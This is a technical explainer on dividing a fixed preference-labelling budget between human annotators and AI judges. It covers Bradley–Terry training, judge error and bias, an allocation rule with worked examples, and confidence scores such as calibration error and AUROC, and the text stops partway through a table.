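# Routing preference queries between human annotators and AI judges under a budget

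## Preference data, human annotators and AI judges

Preference data record which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers collect them to teach language models qualities that nobody can write down as an exact rule, such as clarity or tact. The best-known method that uses them, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), typically takes tens of thousands of judgements. People make these judgements slowly and must be paid, while language models can make them for about a cent each, with errors of their own. Anyone who builds such a dataset on a fixed budget therefore needs a router, a fixed or learned rule that sends each pair of answers to either a person or an AI judge.

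### One preference pair, from prompt to training

A preference pair is a prompt with two candidate answers, one of which a labeller marks as better. For the prompt "Write an out-of-office message for next week", answer A might give the dates and a colleague's address in two sentences, while answer B runs to six friendly sentences and leaves out the dates. Both answers come from a language model, preferably the one in training or a close relative, because different models produce different patterns of text and pairs from an unrelated model teach less. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes the need for pairs from a closely matched model and the cost and labour of collecting them as the two main challenges of preference data.

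An annotator reads the answers side by side, following written instructions, and rates the preference on a scale. A common scale has five points, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. Developers usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only a chosen and a rejected answer. "Chosen" means only that the annotator preferred that answer to the other, so both answers may contain mistakes, or neither may.

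Training turns the label into numbers by way of the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every answer a score r, and the probability that a labeller marks A as better depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the out-of-office message with the dates (A) scores 2 and the friendly one (B) scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability that A is preferred is about 0.73. Scores of 7 and 6 would give the same probability. Fitting the model means minimising the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed label, which here is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. The slope of this loss with respect to the score difference has size 0.27 for a label of A, which pushes the scores further apart, and 0.73 for a label of B, which pushes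 them the other way. If A really is better, a wrong label on this pair therefore pushes the scores almost three times as hard as a correct one.

A reward model is a language model with a small added output that returns one score per answer. Developers fit it to the labels with this loss, then use its scores as the reward signal in reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate scorer. It derives an implicit reward from the language model's own probabilities for the two answers, so the labelled pairs train that model directly (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*).

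### What an AI judge receives and returns

An AI judge is a language model prompted to choose the better of two answers. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) wrote a prompt with an instruction, optional worked examples, the text, two candidate answers, and a closing line such as "Preferred Summary=". The short version of the instruction was little more than a request for a 1 or a 2. The long version defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as a rating manual for human annotators would.

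The judge only needs to write that closing line. A program reads the probabilities that the model gives to "1" and "2" as the next piece of text and rescales them to add up to one. The result is a soft label, say 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, which a reward model can train on directly. The order of the answers can affect the label. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two answers, the largest version of PaLM 2, a family of Google models, still chose the same position for 18% of the pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%. They therefore ran every pair in both orders and averaged the two results.

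Prompt wording affected the AI judge's agreement with human labels less than model size did. On summaries, agreement was 76.1% with a short instruction and 78.0% with a long one that also asked the judge to explain its choice before making it. Adding eight worked examples to the long instruction cut agreement to 69.8%. With the best prompt, agreement fell from 78.0% for the largest PaLM 2 model to 62.7% for the smallest.

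Later pipelines give the judge more information. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a large project that combined human and AI curation of preference data, gave its judges a nearly unchanged copy of the human annotators' guideline, up to eight labelled pairs, and a description of the task, including how objective and how controversial it was. Some of the judges could also search the web. Lambert notes that developers now more often let the judge reason in writing and then name a winner, instead of reading the preference from its probabilities.

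### From Constitutional AI to routing

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the first large documented use of AI feedback, which was to train an assistant at Anthropic to be both helpful and harmless. People labelled 135,296 pairs of replies for helpfulness, and a language model judged another 182,831 pairs for harmlessness. For each harmlessness pair, the judge received the conversation, the two replies as options (A) and (B), and one of 16 written principles drawn at random. Its probabilities for the two options became the soft label. When the judge reasoned in writing first, it usually committed to one option, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Clamping them to between 40% and 60% produced better-behaved models.

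This was a very simple router, in which a pair's topic determined who labelled it, whether or not that pair was easy for the labeller. Bai and colleagues note that they could have mixed human and AI labels within both topics, but kept them separate to show what the technique could do. They also had reason to distrust their earlier human labels on harmlessness, because crowdworkers told to pick the more harmless reply had often chosen evasive ones.

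In the final tests, crowdworkers found the model trained on AI harmlessness labels less harmful than models trained on human labels. Some of that margin probably comes from a change in instructions. The testers were told to prefer a reply that engages and explains over an evasive one when both were equally harmless, but the people who supplied the human harmlessness labels were not. The result is good evidence that a judge with clear principles can replace muddled human labelling, but weaker evidence that it can replace human labelling done well.

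The term reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) comes from the same paper, and Lee and colleagues compared the method directly with human feedback a year later. They trained one model on human labels and one on AI labels, then asked people to compare each with a baseline trained on neither. For summaries, people preferred the AI-labelled model to the baseline 71% of the time and the human-labelled model 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. When people compared the two models with each other, they preferred them equally often. Raters judged 88% of the AI-labelled model's replies harmless, against 76% for the human-labelled model and 64% for the baseline. Combining human and AI labels for summaries gave no improvement over human labels alone. That experiment did not test routing, because it had no rule for assigning particular pairs to particular labellers.

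Active learning chooses which pairs to label, while routing chooses who labels them. Active learning picks the pairs whose labels should teach the model most. The methods that Zhong and colleagues survey, for example, pick those with the largest expected information gain. A project can use either approach alone or combine them. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection in TikTok comments, tested both ways of selecting training comments, active learning and random draws, with both human labels and labels from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A pair may well be worth labeling because the model in training is uncertain about it, but it is worth paying a person to label only if that person is more likely than the AI judge to get it right.

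### Judge error, hard pairs and contested pairs

The reference label is the label treated as correct, usually the majority verdict of a panel of people, and judge error is the probability that the AI judge's label differs from it. If four of five annotators prefer message A, the out-of-office message with the dates, the reference label is A, and a judge that returns B has made an error. With their best prompts, Lee and colleagues measured a judge error of 22% on summaries, 31% on helpfulness and 28% on harmlessness, using a single human label per pair as the reference. They compared the judge's 78% agreement on summaries with the 73–77% agreement among human annotators on the same dataset. This comparison may make the judge look better than it is, because they kept only the summary pairs on which the human annotator reported high confidence.

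Newer AI judges are better, but on at least some tasks they still agree with humans less than human experts agree with each other. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), a study of automated advice on interface design, measured how well two OpenAI models agreed with the majority vote of human annotators, using Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). GPT-5.4 scored 0.48 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.591, while agreement between one human expert and another was 0.724. A majority vote is usually less noisy than one expert's labels, so the experts would probably have scored even higher if measured against the majority vote too.

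An error rate also doesn't show whether a judge's errors consistently favour one kind of answer. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), five AI judges and two human annotators compared the same 30 pairs, in which one answer had headings, bullets and bold type and the other did not. The people chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, and four of the five judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. Two annotators are a small sample, as acknowledged in the study, but a gap of 40 points is hard to attribute to chance. For long answers with references, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that judges disagreed with people in ways that varied with the data, in some cases favouring superficial features such as length or the year of a cited work.

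*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, formalizes RLAIF as replacing the probability that people prefer A with the probability that the AI judge does, so any bias in the judge carries into training. Buying more labels from the same judge does not average that bias away. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias.

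Two kinds of pairs give a judge trouble, and they call for different remedies. In a hard pair, one answer is better, but finding it takes skill or effort. For example, two short programs might both merge overlapping date ranges, but one fails when a range lies inside another. An annotator who runs the code will see the fault. An annotator in a hurry will choose the program with the neater comments, and an AI judge may do the same.

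A contested pair is one on which careful people disagree because their tastes, values or readings of the prompt differ. For example, a woman asks whether she should tell her brother that she dislikes his fiancée. One answer advises telling him, and the other advises silence unless he asks. Ten thoughtful annotators might split six to four, and more time would not make them agree. A second expert makes the label on the date-range programs more likely to be right, but a second annotator on the family question only adds another vote.

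*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) makes the corresponding statistical distinction between recovering a true label from noisy annotations and matching the distribution of human labels. Judge error is a sensible measure for the date-range programs, but on the family question it counts a judge as wrong for agreeing with four people out of ten. A router cannot distinguish these cases from the votes alone, because a six-to-four split can also occur when four annotators miss the bug. The objectivity and controversiality tags in *Skywork-Reward-V2* are one attempt to record the difference before anyone votes.

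### Who labels now, and what a label costs

Anthropic collected its early preference data mostly through the freelance marketplaces Upwork and Amazon Mechanical Turk, then switched to workers from the data company Surge AI for the tests in *Constitutional AI*. According to Lambert's September 2026 account, professional workforces now produce the preference datasets behind the most popular models, and developers typically buy the work from vendors such as Scale AI. Buyer and vendor agree on long written instructions. The data then arrive in weekly batches, typically over six weeks, and buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000. Buyers have to book mathematics and code annotators weeks ahead. Much of this process is not public, and nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI labels behind the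 latest models.

Lambert puts the 2026 cost of one human preference label at about $1 or more, sometimes over $10, and of one AI label at under a cent. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates $1.30 to $1.55 for a human-labelled sample, based on the annotation cost of an older dataset by Ganguli and colleagues. It estimates about 1 to 2 cents for a synthetic pair, including writing both answers and labelling them. By these estimates, a human label costs roughly 70 to 150 times as much as a complete synthetic pair. In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated $0.67 for a human label and $0.06 for an AI label, a ratio of about 11, though for a different task and from list prices. Short, simple items cost far less to label, at 8.3 cents per human label and 0.1 cents per AI label in the TikTok study.

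The estimate in *Human or Synthetic?* counts only the annotators' pay, not the cost of recruiting and training them or checking their work. Hard pairs presumably cost close to $10 a label, the top of Lambert's range, because they need people who can run the code or check the proof. At that price, a human label costs more than a thousand times as much as one from an AI judge.

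## Dividing a fixed budget between human and AI labels

Human labels cost a dollar or more each and AI labels about a cent, so an AI judge can label a whole dataset for a small part of the budget. Judging 10,000 pairs costs about $100. A developer with $2,100 then has $2,000 left, enough for people to label one pair in five at a dollar each, and must decide which pairs to send them.

### The allocation rule

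Four quantities determine whether a pair should get a human label. Judge error is e, and human error, h, is the chance that one person's label differs from the reference label. The price of that person's label is c. The value v is the harm from a wrong label on this pair, relative to one on an ordinary pair. A developer might set v at 1 for most pairs and 3 for questions about medicines.

If the judge labels every pair, the expected harm is the sum of v × e over the dataset. A human label on one pair replaces the judge's label and lowers that pair's expected harm from v × e to v × h. The saving is v × (e − h), where e − h is the human advantage. So, for any choice of pairs to send to people:

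expected harm = (sum of v × e over all pairs) − (sum of v × (e − h) over the pairs sent to people)

The choice affects only the second sum. The developer therefore wants to make that sum as large as possible with the money left after the judge has labelled everything. This is a knapsack problem, the puzzle of filling a bag of limited size with the most valuable contents. The bag is the remaining budget, and each human label takes up its price. In the fractional version of the puzzle, where the packer may put in part of an item, the best method is to rank the items by value per unit of size and pack from the top. For labels, that gives:

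priority = value × human advantage ÷ human price

Buying labels in descending order of priority until the money runs out is the best plan, because any other plan can be improved by a swap. Suppose a plan includes a label that saves 0.05 errors per dollar but omits one that saves 0.15. Moving one dollar from the first to the second removes another 0.10 errors at no extra cost. Labels can't be bought in fractions, but rounding affects only the last purchase, so the plan loses at most the saving on one pair.

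If the human advantage on a pair is zero or negative, a human label is not worth buying, even when the judge's error is high and there is money left in the budget.

Under the rule, the judge labels every pair, including those that people will also label. In the $2,100 project, this duplication costs about $20 for 2,000 pairs, enough to buy 20 more human labels. The $20 is usually worth paying because most routers need the judge's output to decide where to send a pair.

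The formula also makes a bigger simplification by assuming that each human label improves only its own pair. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, human-labelled pairs also served as worked examples in the AI judges' prompts and as the test set for choosing between versions of the reward model. The stage with human annotators produced roughly 1 million pairs, and the next stage curated tens of millions without further human labelling. The formula still applies to a project like this, but v must include each human label's effect on all the AI labels it shapes, which is hard to estimate in advance.

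### Ten thousand pairs and $2,100

Suppose the 10,000 pairs fall into three groups, an AI label costs $0.01, a human label costs $1, and every wrong label does the same harm.

| Kind of pair | Number | Judge error | Human error | Human advantage | Wrong labels from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6,000 | 5% | 5% | 0 points | 300 |
| Hard | 3,000 | 25% | 10% | 15 points | 750 |
| Contested | 1,000 | 45% | 40% | 5 points | 450 |

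On a question that splits people six to four, such as the one about the brother's fiancée, a randomly chosen annotator will disagree with the majority 40% of the time. The 40% human error on contested pairs therefore does not mean that the annotators are careless.

With the judge alone, 1,500 labels are wrong, or 15%. If the developer spends the remaining $2,000 on human labels for pairs drawn at random, people label about 1,200 easy pairs, 600 hard ones and 200 contested ones. Errors fall by 90 on the hard pairs and by 10 on the contested pairs, and stay the same on the easy pairs. That leaves 1,400 wrong labels, or 14%.

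Ranking pairs by human advantage removes more errors than the more natural plan of sending people the pairs on which the judge errs most. When human advantage sets the order, all 2,000 labels go to hard pairs, which removes 300 errors and leaves an error rate of 12%. When judge error sets the order, all 1,000 contested pairs go first, which removes 50 errors, and the other $1,000 goes to hard pairs and removes 150, leaving 13%. The developer spends $6.67 per error removed when ranking by human advantage, $10 when ranking by judge error, and $20 with random labels. However, ranking by human advantage sends no contested pairs to people, so nobody looks at the questions on which people differ most.

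That result depends on the price. Suppose that hard pairs need a programmer at $10 a label while the others still cost $1. A human label now prevents 0.015 errors per dollar on a hard pair and 0.05 on a contested pair, so contested pairs come first. The $2,000 pays for all 1,000 contested pairs and only 100 hard ones, and the error rate falls only to 14.35%. If a wrong label on a hard pair does four times as much harm as one on a contested pair, the harm prevented per dollar on a hard pair rises to 0.06, and hard pairs come first again. Developers who rank pairs by error rates alone ignore both price and harm.

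The example also assumes that the developer knows which group each pair belongs to, but a real router has to predict it. If the router targets hard pairs but a third of those it selects are easy, the 2,000 labels cover about 1,333 hard pairs and remove 200 errors. That leaves an error rate of 13%, no better than a perfect ranking by judge error. If two-thirds were easy, the error rate would be 14%, the same as choosing at random.

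### The cost–quality curve and where to stop

A cost–quality curve plots label quality against the money spent. The table gives the points for the same 10,000 pairs, with quality measured by the percentage of wrong labels.

| Total spent | Human labels | Random order | Highest judge error first | Largest human advantage first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| $1,100 | 1,000 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 13.5% |
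| $2,100 | 2,000 | 14% | 13% | 12% |
| $3,100 | 3,000 | 13.5% | 11.5% | 10.5% |
| $4,100 | 4,000 | 13% | 10% | 10% |
| $10,100 | 10,000 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The slope at any point is the priority of the next label. When the pairs with the largest advantage are labeled first, each dollar removes 0.15 errors until the hard pairs run out at $3,100, then 0.05 errors until the contested pairs run out at $4,100. The curve is flat after that, because another $6,000 spent on easy pairs would remove no errors. Since this rule buys the best labels first, its curve can only become flatter as spending grows. The random curve is a straight line between the same two ends. The curve for ranking by judge error starts along the random line, because its first 1,000 labels go to contested pairs, and it meets the largest-advantage curve only at $4,100.

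If the budget is not already fixed, the slope can also be used to set it. Human labels cost $6.67 per error removed on hard pairs and $20 on contested pairs. A developer who would pay $10 to avoid a wrong label should stop at $3,100, and one who would pay $25 should spend $4,100.

Hardly anyone knows how much harm a wrong label does, so it is more practical to compare the next human label with the best other use of the same dollar. At 1 to 2 cents for a complete synthetic pair, a dollar buys 50 to 100 new pairs, which probably improve the model more than one corrected label while the dataset is small. In *Human or Synthetic?*, most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars, and extra pairs then added little or made the model worse. Human labels look like a better purchase once extra synthetic pairs stop helping.

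Another option is to buy a second and third human label for pairs that already have one. If three people each err on 10% of hard pairs, and their errors are independent, the majority errs on 2.8%. The two extra labels remove 0.072 errors for $2, or 0.036 per dollar. In the example, they would be the next purchase after the contested pairs and would bring the curve below 10%. Independence is a generous assumption, though, because all three annotators may miss the same hidden bug in a program with neat comments.

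### Calibration and audit labels

To estimate the judge error rate used in the example, a developer needs a calibration set, which is a random sample of pairs with human labels. To estimate the human error rate as well, the developer needs several people to label each pair, because one label per pair isn't enough to measure how often single labels are wrong. These labels cost as much as any others, but developers often leave them out of the budget.

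Suppose the developer has five people label each of 200 random pairs, at a cost of $1,000. The majority labels replace the judge's on those pairs, which removes about 30 errors. The remaining $1,000 goes to hard pairs and removes 150. The final error is 13.2% instead of 12%, so calibration eliminates more than half of the gain over random labelling. A smaller set of 100 pairs with three labels each costs $300 and gives a final error of 12.3%, but it contains only about 30 hard pairs and 10 contested ones. An error rate of 25% measured on 30 pairs has a standard error of about 8 points, so it is a weak basis for ranking. A learned or carefully tuned router makes more sense for a large project, which spreads the cost of calibration over many more pairs.

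An audit sample, a random set of pairs sent to people regardless of the router's decisions, also costs money. In the example, 200 audit labels remove about 10 errors, while the same $200 spent on hard pairs would remove 30. The audit therefore leaves about 20 more errors uncorrected, but it shows whether the router works.

Evaluation research has a formula for this kind of split. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) considers a team that scores many answers with a cheap AI judge and uses a smaller set of expensive, trusted labels to correct the scores. The uncertainty of the final estimate has one part that shrinks as the number of judge scores n grows, and another that shrinks as the number of trusted labels m grows. Minimising the total for a fixed budget gives a square-root rule:

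m / n = √( (judge price × calibration variance) ÷ (trusted-label price × evaluation variance) )

If a trusted label costs 100 times as much as a judge score and the two variances are equal, the best ratio is one trusted label for every ten scores. About 91% of the money then goes to trusted labels. By the same rule, the team should buy more trusted labels if calibration accounts for a larger share of the uncertainty than of the budget.

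*Causal Judge Evaluation* used trusted labels for 5% of the items in its experiment, compared with the roughly 17% given by the formula. The smaller share was still enough to rank the systems under test correctly 94% of the time, at one-fourteenth of the cost of using trusted labels throughout. A team that needs only a ranking therefore needs fewer labels than one that needs a precise number.

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) applies a similar budget rule to individual items. It estimates an average human rating from cheap automated ratings, pays for a human rating only where it is worth the price, and stops when the money runs out. Both methods aim for an accurate average over many items, but a dataset builder also cares which individual labels are wrong, because the model will train on each of them.

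### Price against information

*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a budget between two kinds of human label. Two AI models each guess a score for every item for free. For one unit of money, a person gives a preference, saying which guess is closer to the truth. For a higher price, ρ, a person supplies the true score, which also settles which guess was closer. The method starts with a small batch of items with true scores, then assigns each remaining item probabilities of receiving a true score, a preference or no human label. It chooses the probabilities that make the final estimate as precise as the budget allows.

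The theory includes a simple test for whether preferences are worth buying. Let G_label be the information that a true score adds beyond the free guesses, and G_pref the information that a preference adds. When the kind of label does not depend on the item, the best plan includes preferences if:

ρ > G_label ÷ G_pref

If a true score adds ten units of information and a preference adds two, preferences are worth buying once a true score costs more than five times as much as a preference. This is the same comparison as dividing human advantage by price. Here, though, the human preference is cheaper than the true score, whereas in routing it is more expensive than the AI label.

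Dong and colleagues also prove that preferences cannot entirely replace true scores when the scores contain information that preferences lack. In that case, the uncertainty of the estimate grows without limit as the share of true scores falls towards zero. Similarly, a project that collects only AI labels for a preference dataset cannot detect an error that the judge makes consistently.

The researchers tested the method on 5,512 online requests, each with a politeness score averaged from five human raters, and estimated how politeness relates to hedging phrases such as "maybe" and "I think". The free guesses came from GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model. Over 100 repetitions, the 90% confidence intervals were shortest when the choice of label depended on the item, somewhat longer when it did not, and longest when all the money went to true scores. The intervals still contained the right answer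 about 90% of the time. The researchers computed each preference between the two guesses from the human scores instead of asking annotators to compare them, so the preferences had none of the noise of real comparisons.

The first batch was also large, with 1,000 items that had true scores, compared with 2,000 items drawn in the second stage. It would therefore cost half as much as buying true scores for the whole second stage. The method treats the first batch as already paid for and does not use it in the final estimate. A developer who had to pay for it would save much less.

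### Measured budgets on other labelling tasks

Researchers have measured what a labelling budget buys more often for simple labelling tasks than for preference pairs. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, the task was to decide whether a German TikTok comment expresses hostility towards immigrants. Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 comments. The 3,800 training comments had one label each, while the 1,200 used for development and testing had several, with the majority label taken as correct. The table shows macro-F1 scores for classifiers built on four language models. Macro-F1 averages performance over hostile and non-hostile comments, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

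| Training labels | Cost | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base | german-bert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 530 human, random | $44 | 0.677 | 0.690 | 0.702 | 0.695 |
| 530 human, active learning | $44 | 0.703 | 0.706 | 0.704 | 0.714 |
| 3,800 human | $316 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 | 0.740 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 | 0.736 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 | 0.718 |

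Classifiers trained on 3,800 human labels and on 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels scored almost the same for three of the four models, and the GPT-5.2 labels did better on ModernGBERT. The average human advantage in the allocation rule was therefore about zero or slightly negative, so human labels on randomly chosen comments would have been a poor use of the budget. More AI labels helped on three models and hurt on german-bert. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model that the researchers ran on their own hardware, roughly matched human labels when it labelled the full pool. Active learning gave only small and inconsistent gains over random selection, perhaps because another model had already removed the irrelevant comments.

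The gap between GPT-5.2 and the annotators varied widely by topic, which the averages do not show. GPT-5.2 marked comments about border control as hostile 49 percentage points more often than the annotators did, while its rate on several other topics was close to theirs. Human labels might have been better on border control, and a router might have been able to use that advantage. The study did not test routing, since every classifier was trained entirely on human labels or entirely on AI labels. Border-control comments were also too rare to affect the overall scores much.

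Better instructions for the AI judge produced some of the gains that extra human labels might have produced. When GPT-5.2 was asked one overall question, it marked 30.2% of the comments as hostile. When it first decided whether a comment mentioned immigrants and then whether it portrayed them negatively, it marked 21.8%, close to the 21.7% in the human evaluation set. With 3,800 labels, the two-question version raised classifier scores by 0.018 to 0.050. Rewriting a prompt costs very little and can lower judge error on every item, so a developer should do it before buying human labels in bulk.

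At the reported prices, the full AI-labelled set cost about a tenth as much as the human one, excluding the reference labels that both approaches need for evaluation. The six annotators made about 8,150 judgements for $416, or roughly 5 cents each, and more than half of these were for the 1,200 evaluation comments. Adding about $220 for the evaluation labels and $6 for filtering brings the AI route to around $255 and the human route to around $420, so the human route costs less than twice as much at this size. The ratio would rise again with a larger dataset because the evaluation set would not need to grow in proportion.

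In *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment*, Liyanarachchi, Tran and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to route lines of song lyrics to human or AI annotators. Three people and three language models (GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and LLaMA 3) first rated 652 lines for how pleasant and how intense the emotion was. The classifiers then learned to predict whether a person or a model would give the better rating, defined as the one closest to a weighted consensus of all six ratings. The researchers estimated that about 74% of lines could go to models and that this would cut human labour by 70% on a larger collection of 42,000 lines.

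Those two figures are projections, and the measured results are much weaker. The four classifiers chose the right kind of annotator 62–67% of the time, compared with about 52% for always choosing a model. The most accurate classifier found only 48% of the lines on which a person was the better annotator. Part of the projected saving therefore comes from sending models lines that should have gone to people. Liyanarachchi and colleagues did not report how accurate the combined dataset would be at that saving. Their classifiers also used disagreement between the human annotators as an input, which is unknown until people have labelled the line.

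The estimated bill for human labelling also looks too high. They give A$87,500 for 42,000 lines, at 120 lines an hour and A$25 an hour. At those rates, one label per line would cost A$8,750, and three labels per line would cost A$26,250. Their account of the fixed costs is more useful. They estimated that writing prompts, checking results and preparing the reference set took 20 to 25 hours of expert work. They judged the router not worth building for fewer than 1,000 lines, roughly break-even between 1,000 and 10,000, and clearly worthwhile above that.

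Neither study used preference pairs, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often an AI judge picks the wrong answer. TikTok comments have a median length of 14 words, while a preference pair can contain two long answers that an annotator must read and check. The studies' way of counting costs still applies. Developers should compare human and AI labels first at equal volume and then at equal cost, include the cost of the reference labels, and measure a router by the errors it removes as well as the labour it saves.

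### Preference data at matched budgets

*Human or Synthetic?* made the comparison with preference data. The researchers trained three small models (7 or 8 billion parameters) on $100 to $1,000 worth of human or synthetic pairs, and also tested a human budget of $13,000. They measured quality by win rate, the share of test prompts on which a separate AI judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer.

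Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget where both were tried. At $1,000 or less, a developer could afford only 76 to 769 human pairs, and models trained on the human helpfulness data performed about as they had before training. With $13,000 of human helpfulness data, two of the three models beat the best synthetic result, but none did on summaries.

For Qwen-2.5-7B, training on a small amount of human summary data made the model worse. Its win rate fell from 0.41 before training to 0.20 after training on 230 human pairs, and returned to its starting level only at about 6,000 pairs. Label error in the worked example never gets worse before it improves, because the judge labels all 10,000 pairs and human labels only replace some of them. At low budgets, the main problem seems to be that a developer who buys human pairs instead of AI-labelled pairs ends up with a tiny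 dataset.

The researchers also split a fixed $13,000 budget, spending 95% to 99% on human data and the rest on synthetic data. A human pair costs about 130 times as much as a synthetic one, so even 1% of the budget buys a lot of synthetic data. On helpfulness, a 99/1 split gives about 9,900 human pairs and 12,700 synthetic ones, and a 95/5 split gives about 9,500 and 64,000. The average result for a mixture almost never beat the better of the two sources used alone. On summaries, for example, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.52 to 0.56 with the mixtures, 0.59 with human data alone and 0.72 with synthetic data alone.

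This is a reasonable reason to be wary of mixing data by dollar share, but it does not test the allocation rule, because the two sources had different prompts and answers and no router decided which pairs people should label. An AI judge also did the scoring, which could favour models trained on another AI judge's labels. Two of the researchers checked 50 summary comparisons by hand and agreed with each other on only 60% of them, so the measure behind the summary results is noisy.

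The human data also varied a lot in quality. Models trained on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, scored below their untrained versions. Models trained on HelpSteer3, where annotators compared assistant answers under written guidelines, improved steadily with more data. The human error in the allocation rule therefore depends on who gives the labels and how, so developers have to measure it for their own annotators. *Human or Synthetic?* leaves open whether a small amount of targeted human data could raise the performance ceiling of synthetic data at a lower cost.

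## Signals that an AI judge's label may be wrong

A router has to use the prompt, the two answers and the AI judge's output to predict which of the judge's labels are wrong. Most routers rely on a confidence score, which should be high when the judge's label is right and low when it is wrong. The developer can read the score from the judge's output probabilities, ask the judge for it, or compute it from how often the label changes across repeated runs.

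### Calibration error and AUROC

Researchers evaluate confidence scores with two measures, which can disagree. Suppose a judge labels five pairs with 0.95 confidence and gets four right, and labels another five with 0.75 confidence and gets three right.

Expected calibration error compares the confidence with the share of labels that are actually right. The usual method sorts the labels into bins of similar confidence and averages the gaps:

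calibration error = sum over bins of (labels in bin ÷ all labels) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Accuracy is 0.80 in the upper bin and 0.60 in the lower one. Each is 0.15 below the judge's confidence in that bin, so the judge is overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.15.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the confidence scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right label has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The seven right labels and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. The right label has the higher confidence in eight pairs, the wrong label has it in three, and the other ten are ties. The AUROC is therefore (8 + 5) ÷ 21, or 0.62.

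Subtracting 0.15 from every confidence would cut the calibration error to zero but leave the AUROC at 0.62. A judge that gave 0.70 to all ten labels would also have a calibration error of zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5, and a router could not use its confidences to rank pairs. A router that ranks pairs mainly needs a high AUROC. Calibration matters when the developer uses the confidence as an error rate in the allocation rule, since 0.75 means a judge error of 25% only if the score is calibrated. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than a low AUROC, because a calibration set shows how far to shift the confidences, but no shift changes their order.

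### Label probability and stated confidence

The simplest confidence score is the probability the judge assigns to its chosen label. It adds no cost to labeling if the model's provider makes the probabilities available.

An AI judge's confidence is usually too high. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a judge on 490 pairs of answers. Most of its probabilities that answer A was better were above 0.8 or below 0.2. Those above 0.8 averaged 0.98, but A was better in only 61% of those pairs. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes the same problem as pervasive among AI judges.

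Letting the judge reason in writing first makes the probability even less informative. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured the spread of GPT-4o's judgements on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human votes. With the two options at 0 and 1, the average standard deviation was 0.114 when GPT-4o answered at once and 0.012 when it explained its choice first. After an explanation, almost every label had a probability close to 1. Bai and colleagues (2022) clamped their soft labels because of the same effect.

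A developer can also ask the judge for the probability that answer A is better. In Landesberg's comparison, these stated probabilities had an average calibration gap of 0.12, against 0.27 for the output probabilities. But the stated probabilities were useful mainly below 0.2 and above 0.8. When they averaged 0.29, 0.43 and 0.69, A was better 41%, 53% and 46% of the time, respectively.

Stated confidence does worse when the test is AUROC, which measures how well a score separates right labels from wrong ones. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested four open-weight judges on three sets of human preferences, and the AUROC of stated confidence was between 0.45 and 0.50 in all twelve cases, no better than chance. With Llama-3.1-70B on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models, stated confidence was about right on average, with the lowest calibration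 error of the four scores tested (0.073), but its AUROC was 0.472.

### Swapping the two answers

A label that reverses when the two answers swap places deserves little trust, and testing for this takes one extra judge call per pair.

Averaging the judge's probabilities from both orders, as Lee and colleagues did for their labels, gives a router more information than recording only whether the label reversed. Suppose the judge gives the out-of-office message with the dates a probability of 0.90 when it comes first and 0.30 when it comes second. The average is 0.60, so the judge barely favours that message. Badshah and colleagues turn this average into an uncertainty score with the entropy formula, which is highest at 0.5. With two options, ranking pairs by how close their averages are to 0.5 gives the same order, so a developer can skip the formula.

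Swapping the order of the two texts exposes errors that a single order hides. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) studied judges that compared the relevance of two texts. Gemma, an open-weight Google model, was almost as confident when it was wrong (0.964 on average) as when it was right (0.979). On about 75% of the pairs that ended as ties, the judges' confidence was above 0.95 in both orders, even though the two preferences contradicted each other. Averaging two such results gives a number close to 0.5, which marks the pair as uncertain.

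The table shows the AUROC that Badshah and colleagues measured on Chatbot Arena.

| Confidence score | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.476 | 0.472 |
| Label probability, one order | 0.697 | 0.735 |
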